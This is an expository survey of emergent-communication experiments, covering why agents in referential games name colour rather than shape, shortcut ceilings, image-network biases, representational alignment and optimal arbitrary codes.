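Choi and colleagues observed agents settling on colour in a different task. Their listener sees one image and must decide whether it shows the same kind of object as the speaker's image. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* calls this type of game "descriptive-only", because the listener has no second candidate to compare with the first. The formula for K candidates does not apply, but one can count the possible pairs instead.

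In early runs, Choi and colleagues paired the objects at random. Accuracy levelled off between 90% and 92%, and the messages were roughly the same for all objects of one colour. They explained that agents can reach about 90% by naming only the colour. If the speaker has a red sphere and says only "red", the listener may be looking at any of 40 kinds of object. It correctly answers "different" for the 35 kinds that are not red and "same" for the red sphere. It is wrong only for the red box, cylinder, capsule and ellipsoid, so it answers correctly for 36 of the 40 kinds, or 90%.

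The count is right for a listener that answers "same" whenever the colours match, but this is a poor strategy. When pairs are truly random, the two objects match in one round out of 40, so a listener that always answered "different" would be right 97.5% of the time without reading any messages. Even when the listener knows that the colours match, "different" is the better answer, because four of the five objects of that colour have the wrong shape.

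So 90% is not a ceiling for random pairs, and it is odd that training stopped there. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the early runs already included extra matching pairs. If a quarter of the pairs had matched by design and the rest had been random, a listener that went by colour would have scored 92.5%, and one that always answered "different" only about 73%. The messages are better evidence that these agents ignored shape, because they hardly varied between objects of the same colour.

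Choi and colleagues then changed the mix of pairs so that ignoring shape would hurt performance much more. The table shows the new mix and how well a listener that uses only colour would do.

| Share of pairs | Colour | Shape | Listener that goes by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Same | Same | Always right |
| 30% | Different | Same | Always right |
| 20% | Same | Different | Always wrong |
| 25% | Random | Random | Right in 90% of cases |

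Its accuracy would be 25% + 30% + 0% + 22.5%, or 77.5%. This time the figure is the most that agents naming only the colour can achieve, because slightly more than half of the pairs that share a colour are full matches, so "same" is the best answer to them.

A listener that always answers "different" is right about 74% of the time on this mix, and naming the colour alone raises that by only three points. Naming the shape alone adds nothing, because most pairs that share a shape differ in colour, so the listener should answer "different" whether or not the shapes match. Almost all the benefit comes from naming both attributes, mostly on pairs with the same colour and different shapes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* states the general principle that a distractor differing from the target in one detail forces the message to include that detail.

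### How the messages changed

On the new mix, the listeners began by always answering "different". Accuracy passed 90% after about 7,000 rounds of training, each of 20 games with batches of 50 images. By then the agents were far above the colour-only ceiling, but their language had no visible order. Each agent used between 40 and 80 messages for a single kind of object, and the two agents had no messages in common. Choi and colleagues concluded that the agents were focusing on differences between individual images. Accuracy above the ceiling therefore rules out a language that names only colour, but agents can reach it well before they have recognisable words for colour and shape.

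The order came later. At round 16,760, training accuracy was 98.0%, and the agents used between one and four messages for each kind of object, most of them shared. The beginning of a message now mostly gave the shape and the end gave the colour. For red objects, the pattern was almost completely regular:

| Object | Usual messages |
|---|---|
| Red box | aaaac, aaaae |
| Red cylinder | aaac, aaae |
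| Red sphere | aac, aae |
| Red capsule | ac, ae |
| Red ellipsoid | c, e |

The number of *a*'s gives the shape, and a final *c* or *e* means red. For blue, white, cyan and magenta objects, the agents mostly used runs of *b* instead. But the cyan box had a message of twenty *a*'s that fitted no rule, and the blue box shared its messages with the cyan cylinder, so the listener sometimes confused the two.

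Choi and colleagues also tested these agents on all 1,600 pairings of the 40 kinds of object and found an average accuracy of 95.4%. On this set, a listener that always answered "different" would again get 97.5%, although one that went by colour would get only 90%. The 98.0% accuracy from training is better evidence, because neither strategy gets beyond 77.5% on the changed mix of pairs used in training.

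The two sets of runs are not a controlled experiment, because the pairs may not have been the only thing that changed. Choi and colleagues mention the colour-only runs as something they noticed early in their research, and they also found that alphabet size and maximum message length affected the language. Still, the result fits the calculation, since agents named both attributes once naming only one had become nearly worthless. It also means that networks that look at coloured shapes do not always settle on colour.

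### Colour where colour is not enough

Mu and Goodman had agents communicate about sets of objects. The sender, which they call the teacher, sees ten targets that fit a concept such as "red triangle" and ten distractors that do not. The student must decide whether each image fits, so chance accuracy is 50%. Training easily got stuck at about 83% accuracy, with the agents attending to colour and ignoring shape.

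The number follows from the way the experimenters chose the images. For "red and triangle", every target is a red triangle. A third of the distractors are triangles of another colour, a third are red but not triangles, and a third are neither. A student that accepts everything red gets all the targets right and two thirds of the distractors. Since targets and distractors are equally common, its accuracy is

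½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 5/6, or 83.3%

For "red or triangle", a third of the targets are red but not triangles, a third are triangles but not red, and a third are both. The distractors are neither. The same student now gets all the distractors and two thirds of the targets right, and its accuracy is again 83.3%.

Some of the concepts involve only one attribute, which changes the average slightly. With six colours and five shapes, the rules for forming concepts give 240 that combine a colour with a shape, 42 that concern only colours, such as "blue or yellow", and 30 that concern only shapes. Together these make up the 312 concepts in the experiment. A student that knows only colours can get 83.3% on the mixed concepts, 100% on those about colour and 50% on those about shape. If all concepts are equally common, the average is

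(240 × 5/6 + 42 × 1 + 30 × ½) / 312 = 82.4%

The same calculation for shape gives 80.4%. The plateau is close to both figures, so here too one could not tell from it alone which attribute the agents were using.

In game D, agents named only colour, which was enough to win nine rounds out of ten. Here the experimenters had chosen the images so that colour would not be enough, but the agents still settled on it for a time, with about 17 points left to gain. Limiting the score a shortcut can reach makes its use detectable from the score, but does not guarantee that agents will learn to go beyond it.

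Accuracy improved when the teachers explored more, choosing their symbols from a blend of 90% their own probabilities and 10% random choice. In the finished experiments, agents reached 92% on familiar concepts when teacher and student saw the same images and 88% when they saw different ones. On concepts absent from training, the figures were 87% and 75%. The 75% is well above chance but lower than a language that named only the colour, without error, would score on a similar mix of concepts. Without that comparison, it could easily be mistaken for moderate success at combining colours and shapes.

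### Related games from 2025 and 2026

The main observations of agents settling on colour date from 2018 and 2021, and nobody appears to have directly repeated those games in 2025 or 2026. The agents were small networks that learned to see and communicate at the same time. Bailey and colleagues find that the field still relies heavily on small models and simple environments, so the results remain relevant to much of the research. A few recent experiments address the same questions.

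Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, trained agents on pictures of scenes whose objects varied in colour, shape and size. The receiver had to highlight the region containing the target, and its score was the share of its probability that fell there. In one set of scenes, the six to nine distractors all had the target's shape and size but a different colour, so a language that named colours perfectly would always have identified the target.

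In crowded scenes, only two of 20 combinations of message length and alphabet size beat the 41.7% that a receiver reached with random messages. These two scored 64.3% and 67.9%. In scenes with a single distractor, which could differ from the target in any attribute, most combinations scored around 90% or more, against 62.2% with random messages. The crowded scenes were probably harder for reasons unrelated to language, because the receiver had more objects to find and to confuse. Still, agents may not find a strategy even when it would win every round, so they may score well below the maximum that the strategy allows.

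Künkele and Dobnik also used scenes with four distractors of mixed kinds. They point out that each additional distractor makes it more likely that some object shares an attribute with the target, so the sender needs two or three attributes to describe the target. The formula quantifies this effect.

*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) used the language model gpt-5.4-mini as both sender and receiver. The eight objects were each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. Both agents saw the same four candidates, but only the sender knew which was the target, and it sent messages made of arbitrary letters. When the agents could remember only the last 20 rounds, they won 66% of the late rounds, although three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object.

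If the four candidates are always different, a language that names one fixed feature, such as colour, allows 49.3% in this game, and one that names two fixed features allows 78.6%. The agents therefore did better than a colour-only language could. But because the sender saw the distractors, it had an option that the senders of Lazaridou and colleagues lacked. It could name whichever single feature was most helpful in that round. There are 35 possible sets of three distractors. In 12 of them, one feature separates the target from all three. In another 22, the best feature leaves one distractor that also matches, and in the remaining set it leaves two. The expected accuracy is

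(12 × 1 + 22 × ½ + 1 × ⅓) / 35 = 66.7%

This is very close to the agents' score but, as game B showed, such a match does not establish how they achieved it. Talebirad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the receiver used the four candidates to resolve messages that were ambiguous on their own.

In another of their runs, the agents could keep private notes, and the sender wrote down its policy: "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." The pair reached 88%. Naming two features by default and adding the third only when the round requires it is efficient when the receiver can see the candidates. The experiment provides little evidence about how networks without any language come to prefer colour, because the model already knew the English words for these features. It does show that leaving out an attribute can be a sensible response to the game even for an agent that has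 a word for it.

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) calculated a shortcut's score as part of their experiment in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*. Two language models with fixed weights had to agree on a code for strings of four letters, while a separate program rewrote their instructions based on their results. Each message had twelve symbols, enough for a block of three symbols per letter. If a letter occurs twice in the string, its block occurs twice in the message, so a receiver that doesn't know what any block means can still discard candidates with a different pattern of repeats.

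With eight candidates, chance is 12.5%, but a simulation of naming the colour alone scored 58.9%. Anand and colleagues used that figure as their baseline and treated a higher score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the models had acquired a code. After optimisation, the models beat the baseline on objects they had not seen during play.

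## Why agents settle on colour, and when they do not

There are at least three possible explanations for why agents settle on colour. Experimenters often used more colours than shapes, so naming the colour gave the receiver more information. Colour may also be easier for an image network to pick up. Or it may be efficient to mention only one attribute. All three could be partly true, but they imply different results when experimenters change the images, the networks or the distractors.

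### More colours than shapes

With eight colours, five shapes and two candidates, preferring colour to shape improves accuracy by less than four percentage points, so agents that learn from reward have a small incentive to do so. They also respond to larger incentives. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game A, location was the most informative attribute, and the agents described location instead of colour.

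Agents have favoured colour even when there were as many shapes as colours, or more, so that naming the colour gave no advantage. Game D had five colours and five shapes, and the agents still named only the colour. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) used four colours, four sizes and four shapes, and its agents' messages were mostly about colour. *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (Portelance, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gave shape the advantage, with ten shapes, eight colours and four candidates. By the formula for the single-attribute ceiling, naming the shape would win 86.0% of random rounds and naming the colour 82.8%. Agents trained on random rounds still learned to distinguish colours better than shapes.

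The number of values still has some effect. When Portelance and colleagues compared image sets with eight and four colours, agents distinguished shapes better with four. This advantage disappeared when a tenth of the games could be won only by telling colours apart. They conclude that the number of values matters because it changes how often agents need to make a distinction.

*Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019) tested the role of information without any images. Each object was a list of five features, each with one of four values, which gave 1,024 possible objects. The sender saw only the target and sent a single symbol, and the receiver chose between the target and one distractor. The agents had 1,100 symbols, enough to give each object its own, but used only about 50. They won 98.6% of rounds, close to the 99% that would be possible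 if 50 symbols divided the objects evenly.

To find out what the symbols conveyed, Dessí and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the messages *m* and each feature *v*:

I(m; v) = H(v) − H(v | m)

H(v) is the uncertainty about the feature before the message arrives, and H(v | m) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A message can convey at most 2 bits about a feature with four equally likely values. Averaged over about 1,000 runs, the messages conveyed roughly 0.6 bits about each of the five features. But within a single run, they conveyed much more about three features than about the other two, and which three was arbitrary.

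In a second version, one feature had the same value in 75% of objects. Two random objects then share its value 59% of the time instead of 25%, so agents that named only this feature would win 70.5% of rounds instead of 87.5%. The agents almost stopped conveying it, and their messages carried only 0.07 of a possible 1.15 bits about it. Information about the other four features rose to between 0.76 and 0.84 bits, and accuracy hardly changed.

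Agents leave out attributes that give the receiver little information. But when the attributes were equally informative and the agents received them as lists of numbers, they did not consistently favour any one of them. The agents that favoured colour in balanced games received images, which suggests that the preference comes from how they process images.

### What image networks learn first

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They fed the pictures to two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and applied linear probes to the networks' internal activations. Even in untrained networks with random weights, colour was the easiest feature to recover, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could recover colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional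 layer.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on labels that either colour or shape alone predicted perfectly. AlexNet's activations came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became harder to recover from some layers than before training. In a separate experiment without images, networks could use an easy feature or a harder one that predicted the label 90% of the time. They relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time.

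In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four attributes (colour, shape, size and orientation), each with three values. During training, all four pointed to the same label. If every object in class 1 is a small red ellipse and every object in class 2 is a large blue triangle, a network that puts a small blue ellipse in class 2 must be going by colour. The researchers ran this kind of test on three architectures, with ten random starting points each. All three classified the mixed objects by colour with nearly 100% accuracy, and in two of them the other attributes had no influence. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size rather than shape.

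To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to learn each attribute.

| Attribute | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

They argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. To support this, they disturbed the weights of networks that classified by shape, size or orientation, then trained the networks again. With large enough disturbances, the networks switched to colour.

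How much of the image a feature affects also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on whichever object covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* makes a similar point about handwritten digits coloured red or green.

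*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calculates that the difference between the two colours accounts for about 25% of the variation in pixel values in that dataset. Something similar probably holds for coloured shapes, because painting a red sphere blue changes every pixel of the object, while turning it into a red box mainly changes the outline and shading.

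Better image encoders do not necessarily solve the problem. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied texture rather than colour in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They trained simple classifiers to recognise textured digits from the outputs of ten fixed image encoders, including strong pretrained ones, and tested them on images whose texture belonged to a different digit. The classifiers were right 58.9% of the time if texture had matched the digit only at chance level during training, but 0.5% of the time if it had always matched. In the latter case, they nearly always gave the digit that the texture indicated.

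All these networks were classifiers. If colour and shape always predict the same label, a classifier can ignore shape without losing accuracy. But in a referential game, agents that ignore shape lose every round in which a distractor of the same colour misleads the receiver, so training gives them at least some incentive to learn it. The classifier studies therefore explain why agents learn colour first better than they explain why agents don't go on to learn shape.

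### From seeing colour to naming it

Ohmer and colleagues tested directly whether an agent's vision affects what it communicates. They first trained an image network to recognise all 64 combinations of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it could tell shapes apart, but it treated objects of the same colour as much more alike than objects of the same shape. On a scale where 1 means that similarity perfectly followed one attribute, colour scored 0.633, size 0.101 and shape 0.056. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that colour had more influence because the network receives it directly in each pixel's red, green and blue values.

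The researchers then created networks with other preferences by changing the training labels. To produce a preference for shape, for example, they labelled a red sphere as partly every other kind of sphere too. The agents used these networks, with fixed weights, in a game with two distractors. The sender and receiver usually saw different pictures of the target.

The messages carried more information about the attributes that the networks favoured. Ohmer and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about each attribute a message removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The average was 0.868 for the attribute that the network favoured and 0.468 for the others. The effect was nearly as strong when only the sender's vision was changed, but weaker when only the receiver's was. Since the experimenters changed the agents' vision but not the game, this is good evidence that how easily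 agents see an attribute affects whether they name it.

Agents with the ordinary, colour-favouring network sent messages that were most informative about colour, but they must also have conveyed a good deal about size and shape. With three candidates and four values per attribute, naming one attribute perfectly would win about 78% of rounds, and naming two would win about 95%. These agents won 95.9%. Agents whose networks favoured all three attributes equally did slightly better, at 96.8%.

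### Agents that struggled with colour

Künkele and Dobnik's agents did worst in scenes where colour alone identified the target. The table shows the share of the receiver's probability that fell on the target region. It also includes results for receivers trained separately on English descriptions.

| Distractors | Random messages | Best pair of agents | English descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, differing in any attribute | 62.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
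| Four, of mixed kinds | 49.6% | 84.0% | 92.2% |
| Six to nine, differing only in colour | 41.7% | 67.9% | 95.3% |

The scores with random messages are surprisingly high, given that a receiver picking at random would score about 50% in scenes with one distractor, 20% in those with four, and between 10% and 14% in the most crowded ones. These receivers must have found clues in the images. In the crowded scenes, one possible clue is that the target always had a unique colour, while some of the distractors usually shared one. A receiver could improve its chances by choosing an object with a unique colour. That doesn't work with a single distractor, because both objects then have unique colours. The target's position may have been a clue, but Künkele and Dobnik do not identify the cause of the high scores.

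Only the improvement over random messages can therefore count as communication. The best agents improved by about 34 points in the scenes with one or four distractors and by 26 points in the colour scenes. The worst pair in the colour scenes scored 33.6%, which was lower than the receiver's score with random messages. This problem does not arise in an ordinary referential game, because the experimenters draw the target and the distractors from the same pool, so a receiver without a useful message can only guess.

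Receivers given English descriptions reached 95.3% in the colour scenes, so crowding does not fully explain why those scenes were hard. These receivers could find "the brown cylinder" among up to nine other cylinders when the words had a fixed meaning. The agents seem to have struggled to invent the words and learn to interpret them at the same time.

Künkele and Dobnik also trained the sender by itself to produce English descriptions. In the scenes with four distractors, 98.3% of the shapes it named were correct, compared with 92.4% of the colours and 69.4% of the sizes. A general preference for colour would have produced the opposite result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the sender chose from eight colours but only three shapes. Size had a further disadvantage, since the sender had to decide whether to mention it and often left it out when it was needed.

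The image network is a likely reason for the difference from other experiments. Künkele and Dobnik used a pretrained ResNet-101 and kept its weights fixed. Such networks usually learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where colour is not very important for classification. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from such photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 92% of its original accuracy when the images were in black and white, but only 28% when the researchers cut them into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, so the training images affect how much a network relies on it.

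If the ResNet-101 behaved similarly, shape would have been more prominent than colour in its output. Künkele and Dobnik did not test this inference. The output must still have contained some colour information, because their sender named about 93% of colours correctly. But the inference is consistent with the results of Ohmer and colleagues, whose agents communicated mostly about the features their image networks represented best. Agents may also rely on features that people have no word for. In *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), agents communicated successfully using visual representations that did not capture what the images depicted.

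### Efficiency can favour shape

The third explanation is that agents leave out whatever they rarely need. Dessí and colleagues interpret their results as agents ignoring some features and accepting slightly lower accuracy in return for a simpler code. This explains why a language might cover only some attributes, but not why colour should be among them.

Portelance and colleagues showed that the same pressure can produce a preference for shape. They began with the observation that children, from about the age of two, tend to assume that a new word refers to things of the same shape rather than the same colour. Children may learn this from the language around them, but that doesn't explain how the pattern arose in the language.

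The agents saw objects that varied in shape, colour, material and size, through an image network trained on the same pictures without labels. Portelance and colleagues replaced some of the random rounds with "shape games", in which the distractors differed from the target only in shape. Without shape games, the agents favoured colour. As the share of shape games increased, they became better at distinguishing shapes and worse at distinguishing colours, and the first symbol of their messages conveyed more about shape and less about colour. When 40% of rounds were shape games, the agents strongly favoured shape.

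The agents could neglect colour because random rounds almost never require it. In about one random round out of 100,000, all three distractors differ from the target only in colour. In most other rounds, naming the shape is enough to win. Agents that play only random rounds neglect shape for the same reason.

The agents preferred shape only as long as they needed it. In a second experiment, new agents learned from the previous generation before playing with each other. With 40% shape games, the preference persisted for all 14 generations. When the later generations played only random rounds, it gradually disappeared and accuracy on colour began to rise, even though the first teachers had favoured shape. Park and colleagues saw a much faster reversal in classifiers trained on photographs with added textures. Networks that had learned to rely less on texture correctly classified 30.5% of images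 with a conflicting texture, but only 4.7% after one pass through training images in which texture was again a reliable clue.

Efficiency and ease of seeing therefore both affect which attribute the agents name. How often they need an attribute affects whether they name it, and their image networks influence which one they choose when the game allows a choice. In Portelance and colleagues' random rounds, the agents chose colour, although there were more shapes than colours and efficiency alone would therefore have favoured shape.

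### Is a colour-only message good pragmatics?

One could defend a colour-only message as good pragmatics, meaning that it suits the context. If there is only one red object on a table, a person can describe it as "the red one", and nobody would conclude that the speaker has no word for spheres. Künkele and Dobnik built two of their sets of scenes around a well-known procedure for choosing such descriptions, which Dale and Reiter published in 1995. It goes through the target's attributes in a fixed order and adds those that help to rule out distractors, until only the target fits.

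The defence works only if the sender can see the context. Künkele and Dobnik's senders saw all the objects in the scene, so they could in principle have chosen words to suit the context. In the games of Lazaridou and colleagues, Dessí and colleagues, Ohmer and colleagues, and Portelance and colleagues, the sender saw only the target. If the target was a red sphere, the sender had no information about whether the distractor was a blue box or a red one. Saying "red" in both cases is a reasonable strategy, but it is not a response to the distractors.

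A sender that never sees the distractors can still adapt to the ones that usually occur. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this with objects represented as lists of attributes. In one version, they chose distractors that tend to appear with the target in photographs, so a goat was more likely to appear with a sheep than with an eggplant. Objects that shared a message were then less similar to each other than with random distractors, because the agents had to tell similar things apart more often. This is a kind of pragmatics, but it applies to the whole code rather than to individual messages.

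Saving effort in communication does not justify the colour-only message either, because most of these games do not penalise longer messages within the maximum length. Dessí and colleagues' agents always sent exactly one symbol, and they had enough symbols to identify every object completely. Describing only colour just spared them from learning a larger code.

Human speakers often mention a colour that the listener doesn't need, as in "the red cup" when there is only one cup. But they add the colour to a noun that already names the kind of object. The English descriptions that Künkele and Dobnik used for their colour scenes have the same form, "brown cylinder", although "brown" would have been enough. The human habit is therefore not a precedent for a language that has words for colours but none for shapes.

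Even where the defence succeeds, it justifies the agents' behaviour without showing that they compose. To test whether a sender has a word for "sphere" and omits it when colour is enough, an experimenter could let it see both candidates, keep the red sphere as the target and replace the blue box with a red one. A pragmatic sender would now mention the shape, while a sender with a colour-only language would send the same message as before.

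## Cues that are neither colour nor shape

Agents that don't name colour may still not be using a compositional language, because they can agree on some other property of the images, including one that no person would notice. The agents in Lazaridou and colleagues' game B seem to have done this.

Because researchers can't list such cues in advance and calculate a ceiling for each, they have compared the agents' internal representations, tested the agents on images with no content, and worked out mathematically which codes let the agents win.

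### Comparing how agents represent images

Researchers cannot compare the two agents' image vectors number by number, because the networks have separate weights. Bouchacourt and Baroni instead used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It calculates how similar each pair of images in a set is in the sender's vectors and in the receiver's, then takes the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that both agents rank the pairs in the same order. The same method can compare an agent's vectors with its input. Researchers call agreement on this measure representational alignment.

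Suppose there are four objects (a red sphere, a red box, a blue sphere and a blue box), and any two of them have a similarity of 1 if they share a colour or shape and 0 if they share neither. The table compares these similarities with those for two imaginary pairs of agents. One pair registers only colour. The other treats the red sphere and blue box as alike, and the red box and blue sphere as alike.

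| Objects | Actual similarity | Colour-only agents | Agents with the odd grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere, red box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue sphere, blue box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red sphere, blue sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red box, blue box | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red sphere, blue box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red box, blue sphere | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment with the objects | | 0.5 | −1 |

In both cases, the sender and receiver agree perfectly, so their alignment with each other is 1. Both pairs would also win equally often, because each splits the objects into two equal groups. Agents that align with each other but not with their input have therefore lost or distorted some information, but they may still have kept an ordinary attribute such as colour.

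*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) applies the method to agents that have different image networks and see separately altered versions of the same picture.

### Agents that could communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt the early game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing. A pretrained image network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. The sender saw the target and one distractor, always of different kinds, and sent one of 100 symbols. Both agents saw the same two photographs in one version, and different photographs of the same two kinds in the other, so if the sender saw one beaver, the receiver saw another. The second version was meant to push the agents towards concepts, because they no longer had image details in common.

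The image network had learned to classify photographs, so its output already reflected categories such as "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve the similarities in this output, but the agents drifted away from them. The table gives the average alignment in successful runs (those where the agents won at least 80% of rounds).

| | Same photographs | Different photographs |
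|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 96 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| Sender and receiver | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Sender and input | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Receiver and input | 0.33 | 0.37 |

In the four failed runs with the same photographs, the agents were much less aligned with each other, at 0.39, but the sender stayed closer to the input, at 0.58. This suggests that drifting from the input helped the agents communicate. However, four runs is a small sample, and in the version with different photographs, the sender was no closer to the input in failed runs than in successful ones.

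The drift made photographs of the same kind of thing less alike. In the input, two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the sender's vectors, the figure was 0.57 after training on the same photographs and 1.07 after training on different ones. The similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same kind of thing would have become more alike if the drift had been harmless, with the agents still recognising dogs as a group but no longer noticing differences between dogs, which they never had to tell apart.

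Different photographs did help with broader classes such as mammals and furniture. Similarity within these classes rose from 0.61 to 0.75 standard deviations, but fell to 0.30 with the same photographs.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image vectors with random numbers. The table shows how often the trained agents won, where chance is 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
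|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents could also play the game with random noise, which doesn't depict any objects, so they must have had a strategy that works without concepts. Those trained on different photographs even did slightly better on noise than on the game they had trained for.

One such strategy is to compare the two candidates. For example, the sender could look at just one of the 4,096 numbers and send one symbol if it is higher in the target and another if it is higher in the distractor. A receiver that knew the rule would win every round, whether the agents saw the same photographs or noise. To test whether the sender was comparing candidates, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise vectors. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs.

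The swap test is not conclusive, because a sender that sorted single images evenly into 100 groups would also change its symbol about 99% of the time. Runs with smaller alphabets give better evidence, and Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with as few as two symbols. Sorting images into two groups allows at most 75% accuracy, so agents that get close to 100% with two symbols must be comparing the candidates.

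A sender can make comparisons only if it sees both candidates. In most games with coloured shapes it sees only the target, so these results do not transfer directly.

### When the sender sees only the target

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* repeats the noise test with a sender that sees only the target. The researchers used 1,200 photographs of everyday scenes from MS COCO, 80% for training and the rest for testing, and drew each distractor from the same category as the target. Each agent had a fixed pretrained image network, DinoV2, followed by a trainable layer. Messages had two symbols from an alphabet of 40. The original paper mentions two distractors, but Kouwenhoven's thesis *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025), which includes a revised version of the paper, specifies that the receiver chooses between two images, so chance is 50%.

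After training, the agents also had to tell apart the two images in each of a set of pairs. Some were pairs of noise images, and others came from Winoground, a dataset for testing whether models that handle both images and text understand how words combine. Each of Winoground's 400 pairs consists of two images whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The agents saw only the images, and listing a tree and a car would not be enough to distinguish the images in this example.

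The agents did well on unseen MS COCO photographs. Their scores on noise and Winoground images were lower, but still above chance. The paper graphs the accuracies without giving exact figures, and describes the noise and Winoground scores as comparable. Since the noise images contain nothing to describe, the Winoground score doesn't show even a modest ability to describe relations.

Winoground is also a weaker test of composition without its captions. The two images in a pair may differ in background or lighting as well as in which object hit which. A sender could succeed by using the background or lighting, so success would not establish composition. A low score would not prove that the agents could never learn composition either, because, as the researchers acknowledge, MS COCO is not designed to teach it.

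During training, the agents became more aligned with each other and less aligned with DinoV2's output. This happened with all 42 combinations of alphabet size and message length that the researchers tried, and also when they replaced DinoV2 with two other image networks, ResNet and CLIP. The drift was greatest with CLIP, and larger alphabets reduced it.

Alignment between the agents correlated strongly with topographic similarity (r = 0.84), the usual measure of structure in messages. The researchers suggest that structured messages help the receiver align its representations with the sender's. If so, a change in topographic similarity may partly reflect how closely two agents have adapted to each other, though the correlation does not establish that one causes the other.

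To stop the drift, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

L = (1 − A_sr) + (1 − A_si) + (1 − A_ri)

Here A_sr is the alignment between sender and receiver, while A_si and A_ri are the alignments of the sender and the receiver with the input. With Bouchacourt and Baroni's values for the same photographs, the penalty would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67, or 1.36. Nearly all of this comes from the two comparisons with the input, so penalising only disagreement between the agents would have had little effect.

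The penalty kept the agents aligned with the input and with each other, as intended, and they communicated as well as before about ordinary photographs. Topographic similarity also rose, which is not surprising, because it compares the messages with the same DinoV2 similarities that the penalty trains the agents to preserve. But accuracy did not improve on Winoground, the task meant to require composition.

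They also still did better than chance on noise. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the penalty made the agents more aligned with each other on noise images, at 0.54 rather than 0.43. Since agents whose representations stay close to the images can pass the noise test, passing does not prove that agents have lost track of what the images contain. It does show that they can communicate about images without recognising anything in them, so a high score on photographs is not evidence that they recognise objects.

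### Why arbitrary codes can win

The game itself permits this, as Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more similar than two inputs drawn at random. In symbols, where S(x) is the message for input x,

E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂)] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²]

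They asked whether every optimal code has this property, first in the reconstruction game and then in the referential game, which they call discrimination.

Suppose that in the reconstruction game the agents lose points according to the squared distance between the receiver's output and the original. The receiver's best response to a message is the average of all the inputs that get that message. The remaining error is the variance within each group, so the best sender minimises

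Σ P(m) × Var(X | m)

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. This favours groups of similar inputs. Provided that at least one consistent code is available, every optimal code is consistent.

In the referential game, as in the calculation of the single-attribute ceiling, a receiver with two independently drawn candidates has to guess only when both would get the same message. The best sender therefore minimises

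Σ P(m)²

This depends on how often the sender uses each message, but not on which inputs share a message. The expression is more complicated with more candidates, but it still contains only the message frequencies. If the sender uses all available messages equally often, the code is optimal, however it groups the inputs.

Ben Zion and colleagues use one example to prove that an optimal code can be inconsistent. The inputs are the twelve numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, all equally likely, and there are six messages. The sender uses the same message for a number and its negative, such as 3 and −3. The receiver picks correctly when the target and distractor have different messages, as 3 and 5 do. It has to guess when they have the same message, which happens in one round in six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7%, the highest possible with six messages.

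The code groups the numbers very badly, since 6 shares a message with −6, the number furthest from it. Each pair averages 0, so a receiver that had to reconstruct the number could do no better than answer 0 to every message, as it would if it received no message at all. Pairing neighbours instead (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) makes a large difference to reconstruction but none to the referential game:

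| Numbers that share a message | Accuracy with two candidates | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3, 5 and −5, and so on | 91.7% | 15.2 |
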